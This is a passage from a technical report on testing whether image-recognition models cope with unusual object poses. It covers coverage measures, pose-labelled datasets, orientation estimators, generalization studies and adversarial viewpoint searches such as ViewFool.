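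A collection can cover every pair and still miss most of the full combinations. In the camera example, 48 well-chosen photographs can include all 158 pairs, yet 528 of the 576 full combinations would still have no photograph. The collection might show a bus on its side by day, an upright bus at dusk and a truck on its side at dusk, but never a bus on its side at dusk. Counting triples reveals many of these gaps, since 48 photographs can include at most 192 of the 504 triples, or 38%.

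Conventional software has such faults too. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a medical device error that occurred only when four variables had particular values at once, including 31 elapsed days and a charged battery. Testing only pairs of values would probably have missed it.

Neural networks learn from repetition, so a network may learn nothing from one training photograph of an overturned bus, whereas one test is often enough to expose a software fault. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often each combination occurs as well as whether it occurs. In a pilot study with simple learning algorithms, uneven counts sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped, and adding more data did not always fix the harm. An evaluator should therefore keep the counts and not reduce them to "present" or "absent", though deciding how many examples a cell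 needs is a separate problem.

### Comparing the training data with the place of use

Most of the 576 combinations may never occur on a given road. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) avoided having to define every possible combination by comparing two sets of data directly. Their measure, set-difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of combinations in one set that the other lacks:

SDCC(t) = combinations of t values in deployment but not in training ÷ combinations of t values in deployment

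A result of 0 means that training included every combination found in deployment, and 1 means that it included none.

Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* reports a test of the measure on satellite images of California, in which a model had to tell whether an aeroplane was present. The southern collection had 21,151 images and the northern one 10,849, and the researchers described each image by 12 features with three bins each. A model trained on the south did worse in the north, but surprisingly, a model trained on the north did no worse in the south, despite having about half as many training images. The measure fits this result, since the southern data lacked 12% of the pairs of feature values found in the north, while the northern data lacked only 2% of those found in the south. The explanation is neat, but it rests on a single comparison between two places, and a random guess would have had a 50%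 chance of picking the better training set.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to the problem of pose. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image on four axes: which digit it was, whether it belonged to a group of digits with closed loops, how much ink it had, and where it fell on a map of visual similarity made by a second network. At 45 degrees, the first network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs of axis values had all appeared in training, but only 18% of the others.

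Those figures suggest that coverage can pick out hard images. But the share of pairs in the turned images that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90. The share of training pairs missing from the turned images did rise steadily, but an evaluator looking for gaps in training has less reason to compute it. At 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images counted as covered, and the classifier got 21% of these right.

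This is probably because none of the four axes was the angle itself. Only the similarity map changed much with rotation, and when Cody and colleagues left it out, coverage had no relation to error. A dataset can look complete if the evaluator didn't list the axis where data is missing.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a way to test whether an axis matters. Researchers leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model on the same number of images, and test it on a fixed set that includes every combination. If accuracy drops only on the missing combination, the axes involved belong on the list. On satellite images of aircraft, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both missed planes and false alarms. Season affected only missed planes, and the satellite's tilt away from straight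 down had no clear effect on either.

That last result should not reassure anyone testing a car, because satellite images show every plane from above. With this method, checking all 158 pairs in the camera example would also take 158 rounds of training, which is practical for a small network but not for a very large one.

### Finding out which views photographs show

Photographs from the web do not come labelled with the object's pose, so people have to add the labels. For *ObjectNet3D*, Xiang, Kim and colleagues (2016) had annotators label objects in 90,127 images, nearly all from ImageNet, covering 100 categories. For each object, an annotator picked the most similar of about eight 3D models, then adjusted the six numbers that set the model's pose until its outline lay over the object. *ImageNet3D* (2024) extended this kind of labelling to more than 86,000 objects in 200 categories.

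The labels confirm what the studies of canonical views suggest. *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) labelled three collections of car and aircraft photographs. Azimuth spanned the full circle, but elevation and in-plane rotation clustered near zero because photographers mostly stand on the ground and hold the camera level. *Ultimate3D* (2026) likewise describes the photographs in ImageNet3D as strongly biased towards frontal, eye-level views. The plots of Xiang and colleagues differ considerably between categories, so a total for the whole dataset can hide a gap in a single category.

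Collections made in laboratories also have gaps. Wang and colleagues, who made the Toybox videos of objects turned by hand, point out that most earlier collections with many views of each object used a turntable, which never shows the object's underside.

Labelling every photograph by hand is slow, but using video can speed it up. *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026) started from 114,000 videos of people walking around everyday objects. Software reconstructed each object in 3D and lined it up with a similar object whose orientation a person had already marked. About 1,000 marked objects were enough to label 22.8 million images, and people then checked the result for every video. In a sample of 125 training objects, 92.8% of the labels were within 30 degrees of the correct orientation.

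The camera directions in ImageNet3D and the older Pascal3D+ form a narrow band at eye level when plotted on a sphere. Those in Every9D-22M cover the whole sphere, though frontal and slightly raised views are a little more common. That makes it a useful reference for what the web collections lack, although it too shows objects where people chose to film them, so it probably has few examples of unusual poses such as an overturned bus.

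### Why automatic counts need checking

Neither method can label a billion existing training images, so an evaluator needs an orientation estimator, a model that predicts an object's angles from a picture. *Orient Anything* (2024) introduced one trained on renders of 3D models, for which the exact angles are known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained its successor, *Orient Anything V2*, on 600,000 computer-generated objects and the ImageNet3D photographs. It gives a probability for every degree of azimuth, so it can return two answers for an object with two equally good fronts.

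On five collections of real images, the second version's median error was between 15 and 36 degrees. That is accurate enough to tell front from back in most pictures but too coarse to sort them into 15-degree cells. The estimator may also be less reliable on objects that aren't upright, where the evaluator most needs it, because the instructions for generating its training objects specified upright poses.

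Sommer and colleagues tested both versions and their own network, which they trained on different collections. The table shows the share of answers within 30 degrees of the label. For symmetric objects, answers within 30 degrees of an orientation that looks the same as the label also count.

| Estimator | ImageNet3D | Every9D-22M |
|---|---|---|
| Orient Anything V1 | 48.4% | 37.5% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 62.7% | 46.1% |
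| Own network, trained on ImageNet3D | 64.2% | 28.0% |
| Own network, trained on Every9D-22M | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Own network, trained on both | 65.4% | 57.7% |

Every estimator not trained on Every9D-22M scored lower on that dataset, which has a broader range of views, than on ImageNet3D. Sommer and colleagues attribute much of this drop to ImageNet3D's eye-level bias, which lets a model score well by guessing a typical photographer's angle. The datasets also differ in their objects and image quality, so the drop is not purely an effect of viewpoint. Still, the network trained on both datasets kept its ImageNet3D score and more than doubled its Every9D-22M score, which shows that much of the weakness came from the training data.

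Labeling the angles with a general vision-language model has similar problems. *Ultimate3D* tested several such models with questions about ImageNet3D photographs. The models answered "Front" to most of the orientation questions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly over the possible directions. *Object-Uni* (2026) also treats the direction an object faces as harder to estimate than its position in the picture.

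These errors can distort a count in either direction. An estimator that classifies unusual views as ordinary will make a rare cell look emptier than it is, but even a small error rate on ordinary views can make the cell look fuller. Suppose 10 of 10,000 bus photographs show an overturned bus, and the estimator classifies 5 of them correctly but also labels 1% of the upright buses as overturned. It will count about 105 overturned buses, of which about 100 are upright. That is about ten times the true number, and the gap disappears from the report. People should therefore check the pictures assigned to rare cells, and a random sample of the rest to see what the estimator missed.

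An evaluator can also estimate the mix of views without labelling individual pictures. In *Attribute Descent*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) rendered 3D vehicles and adjusted the camera angle, height, distance and lighting until the rendered set statistically resembled a real one. The final settings then describe the real set. They show, for example, that vehicles on an ordinary two-way road mostly face one of two directions, while those at a junction face many. This method works well for comparing whole datasets, but it can miss rare views, because one overturned bus in 10,000 pictures would hardly affect the match.

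### ObjectNet, a test set made to order

Evaluators can also decide which cells to fill and then ask people to take the pictures. Researchers at MIT and IBM did this in 2019 with ObjectNet, which is unrelated to ObjectNet3D. They recruited people online to place household objects in specified ways and photograph them. According to Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better*, this produced 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, at 50 angles and against varying backgrounds. The performance of leading image-recognition systems fell by 40 to 45% on the new pictures.

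The drop came from both unusual angles and unusual surroundings, such as a kettle in a bathroom, so it does not measure the effect of pose alone. It also describes the systems of 2019. By 2023, the best published models had learned from billions of web images and scored above 80% on ObjectNet.

The test's design has held up better over time than its scores. Because the organisers chose the angles in advance, its mix of angles does not reflect the photographers' habits that shaped ImageNet. But spread evenly, its 50,000 pictures come to only about three for each kind of object at each angle, too few to tell whether a model fails on one particular view.

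### When the training data are closed

Outside evaluators usually cannot count the views in a commercial model's training images, but they can count those in an open collection gathered in a similar way and treat its gaps as likely gaps in the closed one. ImageNet3D is a reasonable stand-in for web photographs, since the same picture-taking habits shape most of them. But a developer may have added rendered objects or video, and a collection a thousand times larger will contain some examples of almost any view.

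A better option is to ask the developer for the counts. A table of 576 numbers is enough to compute the coverage of pairs and triples, and it reveals no photographs. In a talk with the same title as the study of turned digits, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) propose adding such figures to data cards, the documentation that developers publish with a dataset. The evaluator should also ask how the developer obtained the angles and request sample pictures from the rare cells, because a table filled in by an unchecked estimator could be badly wrong.

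If the developer refuses, an evaluator has only the model's failures to go on, and they are weak evidence about its data. Claude's failure on the chart of upward Es, for example, did not occur through the API. Successes are no better, since a model may handle a view it never saw. The evaluator can report a hole and say that missing data might explain it.

### What safety standards ask

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of life-critical software to exercise every condition in the code that can change a decision. For conventional software, this measures how complete the tests are without considering the inputs. Kuhn points out that it does not work for neural networks, whose behaviour is not written out as conditions in code, and argues that testers should measure coverage of the inputs instead.

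ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but does not recognise a truck on its side. Manufacturers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable in unknown scenarios as well as known ones. The standard does not specify a list of poses or a number of images.

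In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operating conditions as a set of parameters, which amounts to choosing axes, and to show that their data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the whole range of those conditions, and representative if their distribution is similar to what the system will meet in use.

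Representativeness and completeness can conflict. A representative sample of traffic may contain no overturned buses, while a complete set with equal numbers of every posture would not reflect how often each occurs on the road. An evaluator can satisfy both demands by keeping two test sets, one with natural frequencies to estimate the overall error rate and one that deliberately fills the rare cells. The guidance lets the applicant choose the parameters and the width of the bins, so a developer who doesn't list posture as a parameter could report complete data without any pictures of vehicles on their sides.

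## Which unseen views a model can handle anyway

A count of empty cells overstates the danger, because networks generalize to some of the views missing from their training data. An evaluator who can predict which ones can focus most of the testing on the rest.

### A grid with cells left out

In their tests on withheld pairings of category and viewpoint, Madan and colleagues arranged their images in square grids, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One grid held photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, each seen from six directions. Another held computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angle between the front and the side.

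They withheld six of the 36 toy cells from training, one in each row and column. From the other 30 they built several training sets of 70,000 images each, spread over different numbers of cells. A set that used 18 cells had about 3,900 images per cell, while one that used all 30 had about 2,300. Every category and every direction appeared equally often, and the withheld cells stayed the same throughout.

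Spreading the images over more cells raised accuracy on the withheld cells but lowered it on the familiar ones. Xavier Boix, the study's senior author, describes this tension in MIT News' *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, saying that as a network gets better at new things, it gets worse at recognising what it has already seen. This is a problem for evaluators because an ordinary test set contains mostly familiar cells. A model trained on less varied images would score higher on it, despite being less accurate on unfamiliar cells.

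Variety helps even when the added views are far from the withheld one. Madan and colleagues started with the closest views and added more and more distant ones, and accuracy on the withheld cells still rose. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from a larger set being more likely to include a close view. Varied views that looked unlike the test images raised accuracy more than a narrower set that resembled them, and extra images of the same cells helped only up to a point. More variety also helped when they trained networks on cars seen from the front round to the side and tested them on cars seen from the side round to the back, directions from which no car appeared in training.

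*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) gives rough estimates of the effect. It uses grids that pair two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour, and measures accuracy on the pairs left out of training.

| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
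| Above 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

These figures somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy, because the researchers kept whichever version of each network scored best on the test itself. They also found that quadrupling the number of images, without adding pairs, still left accuracy on unseen pairs 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is weaker evidence against adding images than it seems, because each value in that experiment had only one partner. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, nothing in the training pictures separates the digit from the colour, so more of the same pictures would not help.

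### Why variety helps

Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' neurons, the internal units that each respond to an image with a number. A neuron that helps to name a car from a new angle should have two properties. It should be selective, responding to one car model much more than to the others, and it should be invariant, responding to that model equally from every direction. With responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the measures are:

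selectivity = (average response to the preferred model − average response to the others) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

invariance = 1 − (highest response to the preferred model − lowest response to it, across viewpoints)

Suppose a neuron's response to a Ford Thunderbird averages 0.9 and ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 as the view changes, while its response to other cars averages 0.1. Its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8. Another neuron responds at 1.0 to a Thunderbird seen from the front, but at only 0.1 from each of the other four directions. If it also averages 0.1 on other cars, its selectivity is 0.47 and its invariance is 0.1. This second neuron is useful for recognising Thunderbirds almost only in photographs taken from the front.

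The researchers combined the two measures by taking the square root of their product, which gives 0.8 for the first neuron and 0.22 for the second. As training covered more cells, the typical score and the accuracy on withheld cells both rose. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, which doesn't prove that such neurons cause the better accuracy.

It does fit another of their results. The networks had to identify both the viewpoint and the car model, and a neuron that identifies the viewpoint must respond the same way to every car model. Two separate networks, one for each task, did far better on withheld cells than one network that did both, even when the pair had an eighth as many neurons. On familiar cells the shared network was as good or slightly better, so an ordinary test would again have favored the wrong design.

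Some tolerance of unseen views comes from the network's design rather than its data. In a test with digits placed in nine positions on a grid, the network normally recognised digits in positions where it had never seen them. When the researchers removed its final pooling step, which averages responses over the whole picture, accuracy on those unseen placements fell to chance. Moving an object across the picture is therefore often safer than turning it, at least for networks of this design.

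A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Ideally, the list for an overturned bus would be exactly the list for "bus" plus the list for "overturned". Uselis and colleagues prove that a classifier could then label every new pairing of object and pose after seeing each object and each pose in only two pairings, provided the separate lists were sufficiently independent of each other. But their networks came close to such addition only after training on more than three-quarters of the pairs, when few were left unseen.

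### Accuracy over every orientation

These grids have only a few viewpoints each. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) varied all three rotation angles in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They rendered 50 aeroplanes and trained networks to identify which one was in an image, so chance accuracy was 2%. In training, between 10 and 40 of the aeroplanes appeared in every orientation, and the rest appeared only in a narrow band covering about 0.5% of the possible combinations of the three angles. Every aeroplane had 4,000 images, whether it appeared in all orientations or only in the narrow band.

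The researchers then tested the partly seen aeroplanes everywhere else. They treated the three angles as the sides of a cube, cut the cube into small blocks and recorded the accuracy in each. The resulting maps have a clear pattern. Networks recognised partly seen aeroplanes in three kinds of new orientation:

- small turns away from a view in the band
- in-plane rotations of a familiar view
- views with the same silhouette as a familiar one, such as an aeroplane from below when training showed it from above

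In the remaining orientations, average accuracy was no better than guessing. Increasing the number of fully seen aeroplanes in training improved the results, but mostly for in-plane rotations. The pattern was much the same for cars, for the asymmetrical block figures that psychologists use to study mental rotation, and for four network designs. Neither halving the number of images nor starting from a network already trained on ImageNet changed the pattern.

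Cooper and colleagues think the network learns about partly seen aeroplanes from fully seen ones because they share parts. If a neuron has learned to respond to a tail fin at many angles, it will respond to a similar fin on an aeroplane shown at only a few angles in training. Consistent with this, when the neurons' responses to fully seen aeroplanes stayed steady between two sets of orientations, their responses to partly seen ones usually did too. Fully seen aeroplanes even helped with a different category, partly seen block figures.

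It is less clear why turning an object in depth is so much harder. The researchers suspect self-occlusion, because the turn hides some surfaces and reveals others.

### A formula for predicting success

Their predictive model puts this pattern into numbers. Any change from one orientation to another amounts to a single turn by some angle φ, at most 180 degrees, about some axis u. The model compares a new orientation θ with every orientation the network has seen for that object, and calculates:

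A(θ) = the largest value of 1 − φ ÷ 180°

E(θ) = the largest value of |v · u|

A measures how close a view is in angle to the training views. It is 1 for a view that training included and 0 for a view half a turn from every training view. In E, v is the camera's line of sight, and v · u measures how closely the rotation axis aligns with it. E is 1 for a pure in-plane rotation and 0 for a rotation about an axis perpendicular to the line of sight.

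Two silhouette terms, S_A and S_E, repeat these calculations after replacing each seen orientation with its opposite, the one with a matching outline. Each of the four values then goes through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps low values near 0, pushes high ones towards 1 and rises smoothly between them:

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(q(p − x^r)))

f(θ) = σ(A) + σ(E) + σ(S_A) + σ(S_E)

Each curve has its own p, q and r, so the model has twelve adjustable numbers. A high f means the network should recognise the object. With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between f and measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition, while a model that predicted success only inside the training band had a very low correlation. For aeroplanes and cars, the in-plane term predicted accuracy better than closeness in angle did, and for block figures the reverse was true. The silhouette terms seldom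 mattered much, but they helped where training showed aeroplanes only from the front, because the network then recognised them from behind.

The correlation is a little less impressive than it looks, because Cooper and colleagues chose the twelve numbers to maximize it. It shows how well the formula describes networks they had already measured, not how well it would predict a new one. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of accuracy, so a network with 90% accuracy in the good orientations and one with 30% could match f equally well.

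### An aeroplane seen only nose-down

Suppose the training pictures show one aeroplane only from above, with its nose pointing to the bottom of the picture, and show many other aeroplanes from every side. The formulas give these values for A and E:

| New view of the aeroplane | A | E | Familiar outline? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose down, tipped 15° towards the camera | 0.92 | 0 | Nearly | Success |
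| From above, nose to the right | 0.5 | 1 | Yes, turned | Success |
| From above, nose up | 0 | 1 | Yes, turned | Success |
| From below, nose down | 0 | 0 | Yes | Probable success |
| Nose down, tipped 45° towards the camera | 0.75 | 0 | No | Uncertain |
| From the side, nose down | 0.5 | 0 | No | Failure |
| Nose pointing straight at the camera | 0.5 | 0 | No | Failure |

Ranking these views only by their distance from the training views would put them in the wrong order of difficulty. The network should handle the nose-up view, even though it is half a turn from anything in training, the greatest distance possible. It should fail on the side view, which is only a quarter turn away, because that view shows the flank of the fuselage and the tail fin in profile, which no training picture of this aeroplane did.

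### Ranking the empty cells

The practical rule is to rank the empty cells by how likely the model is to fail in them and first test the cells where failure is most likely. If training for the car camera in the previous section shows buses upright at all eight headings but never in the other three postures, 24 combinations of heading and posture are empty.

Half of the 24 empty cells are in-plane rotations of familiar views. In eight of these, the bus is on its roof, and to a level camera it looks like an upright bus in a photograph held upside down, whatever its heading. In the other four, the bus is on its side with its front or back towards the camera, which looks like an ordinary front or back view turned by 90 degrees. Of the remaining 12 cells, the four to test first are those where the bus lies across the road with its roof or underside facing the camera, like the truck in the Taiwan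 collision. The last eight are diagonal views that fall between the front or back views and the roof or underside views.

"Bus, on its side" therefore includes all of the hardest empty cells and some of the easiest. An evaluator who tested that posture only from the front might conclude that the model handles it.

The ranking helps an evaluator decide which cells to test first, but the model may still fail on cells at the bottom. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set a low accuracy threshold for counting an orientation as one the network could handle, so accuracy on some of those orientations was barely above guessing. The networks that Abbas and Deny tested did badly after a 90-degree turn about any axis, including the line of sight. It is worth spending part of the budget on cells that the formula rates as safe. If the model fails on them as often as on other cells, the evaluator should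 drop the ranking because it doesn't predict where that model fails.

To use the formula, an evaluator also needs to know which orientations the training data included. For a closed model, the evaluator has to assume a set, such as the level, eye-height views common in web photographs, and the ranking will be no more accurate than that assumption.

### Doubts about in-plane rotation

There is evidence that networks do not really learn to rotate. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, but left out the upright version of one digit. The networks saw the other nine digits at every angle, yet did much worse on the missing upright digit than on new examples of the digit and angle combinations in the training data. More than 1,000 passes through the training data did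 not help. Accuracy recovered only with many more, closely spaced angles.

Their theory explains this by comparing how far apart the classes are inside the network with how far apart successive rotations of one object are. The network handles unseen rotations correctly when the classes are well separated and the rotations are closely spaced. On this account, it interpolates between similar views without having learned that an object stays the same when rotated.

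This seems to conflict with Cooper and colleagues, whose networks recognised aeroplanes up to half a turn from any familiar view. Two differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. The fully seen aeroplanes appeared at thousands of orientations rather than eight. Digits are also a harder test, since an upright 9 looks much like an upside-down 6, which the network has learned to call a 6. Still, the disagreement is a reason to rank in-plane rotations as less risky rather than safe, especially if the training data contain few objects that appear at many angles.

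### Large pretrained models

The evidence for the ranking comes from small networks and rendered objects on plain backgrounds. Nearly all of those networks were trained from scratch, and their only task was to identify the object in the picture. Large models are trained on far more data, and very large training sets reduce the accuracy lost to unusual poses. Published tests of large models address parts of the prediction, but none of those discussed below measures accuracy across all orientations or tests the formula itself.

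Uselis and colleagues tested several pretrained image networks, including CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They left the networks unchanged, trained a small classifier on top using some pairs of properties, and tested it on other pairs. All the pretrained networks handled the unseen pairs better than a network trained from scratch, but none did so perfectly, and all improved when the classifier was trained on a wider variety of pairs.

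Vision-language models' results depend heavily on the task. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), models could recognise a picture turned by 180 degrees, as the in-plane rule predicts, but when given only the original, they often could not work out what the turned picture would show. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open models averaged 84.2% at telling whether an object had rotated. When they had to judge how far, they scored 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks where guessing gives 33.3% and people scored around 90%.

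Turning an image upside down can also lower a model's accuracy. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) tested this on images of robot workspaces, with questions about spatial relations. The objects' positions relative to one another stayed the same, but the stronger models lost accuracy. The accuracy of weaker models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, hardly changed because it was already so low that it had little room to fall. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the drop would have rated the weaker models as more robust.

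A ranking made for naming objects therefore should not carry over to a robot that has to reach for them. For a new model or task, the evaluator could measure accuracy at a sample of orientations, refit the four curves, and check the predictions on orientations left out of the fit. Accurate predictions on those orientations would be evidence for the ranking that the original correlation of 0.8 did not provide.

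## Searching for the views that fail

An evaluator can search for failing views without knowing or guessing what the training data contain, as ranking empty cells requires. The evaluator shows the model an object in one pose after another, using the model's answers to choose the next pose. This works on closed models and can find failing views that nobody thought to list. But a search does not explain the failures it finds, and because it deliberately looks for errors, its results are a poor guide to how often they occur.

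### A pose search, step by step

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 textured 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of them vehicles. They used a renderer, a program that turns a 3D model into a picture, to draw each object on a plain grey background so that the surroundings gave no clues. They tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet. To check that rendering alone did not confuse the classifier, they first rendered 36 ordinary upright views of each object. It correctly named 83.2% of them, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs.

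They then held everything fixed except the six pose numbers and looked for the pose that makes a chosen wrong label most probable:

w* = the pose w with the highest value of f_t(R(w))

R(w) is the picture of the object in pose w, and f_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label t. For a fire engine and the wrong label "fireboat", the search would go like this:

1. Draw ten random poses at each of 30 distances, and keep the one with the highest probability of "fireboat".
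2. Render the object in that pose and read off the probability.
3. Change the pose in a way that might raise the probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, and count a hit if "fireboat" becomes the classifier's answer.

The researchers compared three ways of doing step 3. Random search just tries another random pose. The finite-difference method nudges each pose number slightly up and slightly down, compares the two results, and moves the pose in the direction that helps:

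slope = (error after nudging up − error after nudging down) ÷ size of the nudge

The error is low when the wrong label is probable, so the search tries to reduce it. The third method uses calculus to compute the slope of the error directly. An ordinary renderer does not allow this because it assigns each pixel to a single surface. A differentiable renderer blends the surfaces smoothly instead. The researchers ran each method 50 times for each of 50 wrong labels per object.

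| Method | Median hit rate | Median probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences performed best but needed 18 images per step, where random search needs one. The method stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, which makes nine numbers, and it tests a small change to each in both directions. The comparison also favored random search, because the 50 labels were the ones it had already hit most often. The differentiable renderer did badly because its gradients were noisy, and its score is hard to compare with the others because its lighting and drawing are slightly different. Random search is a sensible place to start when there are only six numbers to vary and the renderer is fast.

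### Small turns and shared errors

The main results came from random poses with no target label. For each object, the researchers drew a million poses at each of three light levels. Inception-v3 was right on 3.09% of them for the median object. Its wrong answers varied widely, and over the 30 objects it gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels at least once. It was usually less confident when wrong, with a typical top probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 when right, but it also made many confident errors.

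The researchers also measured how much an object's pose had to change before the network misclassified it. They started from 100 correctly classified poses per object and changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change found to cause an error was typically 10.3 degrees in yaw, 8.0 in pitch and 9.2 in roll. A shift of 2 pixels sideways or a 5.4% change in the object's size could also be enough. The starting poses included unusual ones, so the figures do not mean that an ordinary upright bus becomes unrecognisable after an 8-degree tilt.

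Other networks also misclassified nearly all of the failing poses. The researchers took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misnamed with at least 90% confidence and showed them to two other ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. AlexNet's result is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong in the same experiments. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in only 27.7%.

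The test on YOLOv3 is more convincing. YOLOv3 is an object detector, which finds objects in a picture as well as naming them, and it was trained on a different collection of photographs, MS COCO. For the 13 objects that could be tested, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misnamed, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had named correctly. As with the rotated objects that fooled Noisy Student, the errors carried over to a model with different training data, and here also to a different task.

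### What the 97% figure means

The best-known result of this work is that the networks misclassify 97% of an object's possible poses. This figure is 100% minus the 3.09% they classified correctly, and it depends heavily on how the researchers chose the poses and scored the answers.

It describes the median object, but accuracy varied widely between objects. Inception-v3 correctly classified 0.29% of jeep poses and 49.88% of umbrella poses. The average over all 30 objects was 7.1%.

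Drawing each angle evenly also does not spread the orientations evenly, because cells near the poles are smaller than cells near the horizontal. A third of the random poses had the vehicle within 30 degrees of vertical, on its nose or tail, compared with 13% in an even spread of orientations.

Distance probably matters more. The ordinary views in the quality check put the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, while the random poses spread it evenly over a depth of 28 units. If the scale was the same, at least 70% of the random poses put the object farther away than any view in the quality check. At the far end, it would look less than a third as wide as at 8 units. Correct answers were concentrated among the closer poses, so part of the 97% comes from the object looking small rather than from strange angles.

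Finally, the network had to pick the exact label, and ImageNet has separate labels for jeeps, minivans, pickups, police vans and beach wagons. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed task", meaning that the picture may not contain enough information to identify the object.

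Experiments with other designs found much smaller losses in accuracy. Abbas and Deny rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time, kept their size fixed, and used only objects that a standard network recognised well when upright. They then made the test harder in stages, and also tested frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around real objects.

| What changed | Loss of accuracy across 38 networks |
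|---|---|
| One rotation, size fixed | 14.5 to 45.5 points |
| Three rotations and size | 24.5 to 78.2 points |
| Real objects filmed from many sides | 5.2 points on average |

The worst network in the second row lost nearly as much as Inception-v3, while the best was still right 75% of the time. The small loss on real videos doesn't show that networks can recognize overturned buses, since such videos rarely show an object from underneath or upside down. A failure rate over random poses is meaningful only alongside the range and sampling rule that produced it, so no single number describes how well a network handles "all poses". For the same reason, the 97% is a poor estimate of how often a car's camera would fail.

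### ViewFool: searching a real object

A pose search needs a 3D model, and an evaluator who wants to test a particular forklift may not have one. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built one from about 100 photographs of an object taken from known camera positions. They used the photographs to train a neural radiance field, a small network that returns a colour and a density for a given point in space and viewing direction. Adding these up along the line of sight through each pixel gives a picture from a new angle.

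A single bad viewpoint is of limited use with a real object. Nobody can hold a camera at exactly the right spot, and the reconstruction differs slightly from the object, so the failure might disappear in a real photograph. ViewFool therefore searches for a whole region of bad viewpoints, described by a probability distribution p:

maximise: average of L(f(R(v)), y) over viewpoints v drawn from p + λ × H(p)

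L is high when the classifier f gives the correct label y a low probability. H is the entropy of p, which measures how spread out the viewpoints are, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, p would tend to shrink to a single worst viewpoint.

In each of 100 rounds, the search draws 50 viewpoints from a distribution, renders them, and adjusts the distribution's centre and width to favour those with the highest error. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it could run on a model whose inner workings are hidden. The researchers limited the camera's angles and movements to keep the object recognisable.

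They tried the method on 100 synthetic objects, where they could compare the reconstruction with the original 3D model. Against ResNet-50, the entropy term (λ = 0.01) widened the typical spread in yaw from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees. This slightly lowered the error rate on the reconstruction over the viewpoints found, from 92.0% to 88.8%, because a wider region includes more harmless views. But when they rendered the original object from the centre of the region, the entropy term raised the error rate from 87% to 91%.

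For each object and model, building the radiance field took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the search took another 4.5. Because this took so long, the researchers published the pictures they had found as a fixed test, ImageNet-V, with 100 views of each of the 100 objects. They ran 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large transformer, was 49.85%.

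Since ImageNet-V contains views chosen to defeat ResNet-50, these scores don't show how accurate the classifiers would be from a typical angle. ResNet-50 failed on 54.0% of random views in the same range of camera positions, compared with 88.8% in the region that the search found. A fixed test also becomes less useful as models change, because it measures how far a new model shares ResNet-50's weaknesses. A model with different weaknesses could do well on it and still fail from other views.

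For the real-camera check, Dong and colleagues used a phone to photograph eight objects small enough to stand on white paper, including a school bus, a shoe and a pineapple. They then searched for bad viewpoints, filmed a video around the worst one for each object, and tested 100 frames.

| Object | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|
| School bus, keyboard, shoe, first warplane | 100% each |
| French loaf | 99% |
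| Pineapple | 95% |
| Second warplane | 81% |
| Orange | 0% |

The model labelled the bus a harmonica and the pineapple a plate. It never misclassified the orange, which fits the earlier results for ball-like objects. It also misclassified four more objects, including a street sign and a traffic light, in ordinary surroundings without the white paper. This is good evidence that the holes were real and not faults of the reconstruction. However, neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, so 100 frames amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests.

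### Grouping errors when nothing can be rendered

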